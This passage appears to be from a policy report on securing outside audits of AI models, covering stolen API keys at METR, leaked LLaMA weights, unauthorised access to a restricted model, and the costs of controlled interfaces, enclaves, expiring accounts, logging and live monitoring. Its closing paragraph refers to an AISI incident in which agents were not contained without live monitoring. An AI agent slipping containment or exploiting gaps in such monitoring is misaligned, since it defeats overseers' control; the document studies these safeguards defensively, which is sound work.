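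The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and Google supported the project. They cover people's malicious or mistaken actions, but leave out government regulators and most misbehaviour by models. A developer following the matrix closely in May would have had little warning of AISI's incident in July.

Its concern with credentials has proved justified. METR (2026) describes two security failures of its own. In one, in March, a researcher without access to sensitive models put an AI-written application on a personal cloud server. A flaw silently switched off the application's login check, and an attacker found the site and took a key for METR's account with an AI company. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits on public models.

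METR did not notice sooner because it often runs huge evaluations and is used to odd error messages. The company had also given it the credits for free, so there was no growing bill to notice, and there was no way to put a spending limit on the key. If the key had given access to a helpful-only model, a stranger might have been able to use it for three weeks.

In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up their logins. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query a database, and the database contained some sensitive model outputs because of a second mistake. An independent researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR believes the attackers never discovered it and that nobody took sensitive data.

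METR now classifies keys to models with safeguards disabled as sensitive, along with keys to unreleased models and hidden chains of thought. Only trade secrets and similar information rank higher. This seems sensible, although a key to a helpful-only model with strong biology skills may be more dangerous to the public than a document about a release date.

Attackers can also gain access through companies that are not auditors. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* attributes unauthorised use of Mythos, a restricted model, to a chain of breaches in third-party tools.

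The developer of a hosted model can cancel a stolen key. But when Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, somebody published the full weights on a file-sharing network, and no one could take them back.

### What protection costs the auditor

With a **controlled interface**, the auditor sends requests to the developer's servers and never holds the weights. This delays the audit least, provided the developer allows enough traffic. Looking for a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 replies requires 300,000 samples, which take about eight hours at ten a second but three and a half days at one a second. The auditor loses more independence, because the developer sets the limits, can see the questions, and could substitute a different model.

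Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site testing for the most sensitive access because the developer keeps control of everything the auditor touches. They also think it is currently unfeasible as a general rule, since governments may suspect foreign visitors of spying. Auditors have to travel, work on the developer's machines and finish in the days allotted. METR spent six days at OpenAI and obtained evidence it could not have got from outside, but OpenAI controlled what METR could publish. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* praised the authors but criticised the terms, and asked for the access and editorial freedom that American transport accident investigators have.

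Classified testing adds further delay, because staff need security clearances and approved equipment. It can end the developer's control over what an evaluator publishes, but only by giving that control to the government.

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. In principle it protects both sides, since the auditor never sees the weights and the developer never sees the test questions. The hardware can also sign a record of what it has loaded, which would help prove that the tested model is the right one. The main drawback is the setup time, and both sides have to trust the hardware's maker. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to keep sensitive inputs private, but did not know whether they could run models with billions of parameters. An enclave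 cannot stop misuse of a helpful-only model's answers, because the auditor has to read them.

**Expiring accounts** cause almost no problems during a test that runs to schedule, but they can make it hard to check a surprising result afterwards. AISI and Anthropic published their replays of the July incident almost three months after it happened, which would have been impossible if nobody could still run the model. OpenAI (2026) deactivated its own prototype after the Hugging Face break-in, and METR could not test it. A better arrangement would let accounts expire but require the developer to keep the tested version and reopen access for a follow-up.

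Key expiry also offers less protection than it appears to. In METR's March incident, a key that lasted one week instead of three might have cut the loss by two thirds, but the attacker also had lasting access to the server and could have collected each new key as it arrived.

A developer's log also lets the developer see what the auditor is testing. Some services offer a setting that stops the developer from recording queries, and METR uses this setting with public models. The auditor can keep its own log of what an agent does and which addresses it contacts without losing independence. Live monitoring is harder, because false alarms interrupt long runs and someone must be available to judge each one.

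Hurel and colleagues also suggest that developers screen an auditing organisation's staff and assess its security before granting access. METR has hired a security lead and pays an outside firm to attack its systems. A university group with two researchers could not easily do the same, so strict requirements would favour a few established evaluators.

None of these five measures would have contained AISI's agents without live monitoring, because the staff were authorised, the keys were valid and the weights never left the developers' servers. Network controls protect more directly, but they matter mainly when a model can use tools. A helpful-only model that answers written biology questions, with no tools and no network connection, cannot contact anyone, so the developer can concentrate on who holds the key and what happens to the answers.
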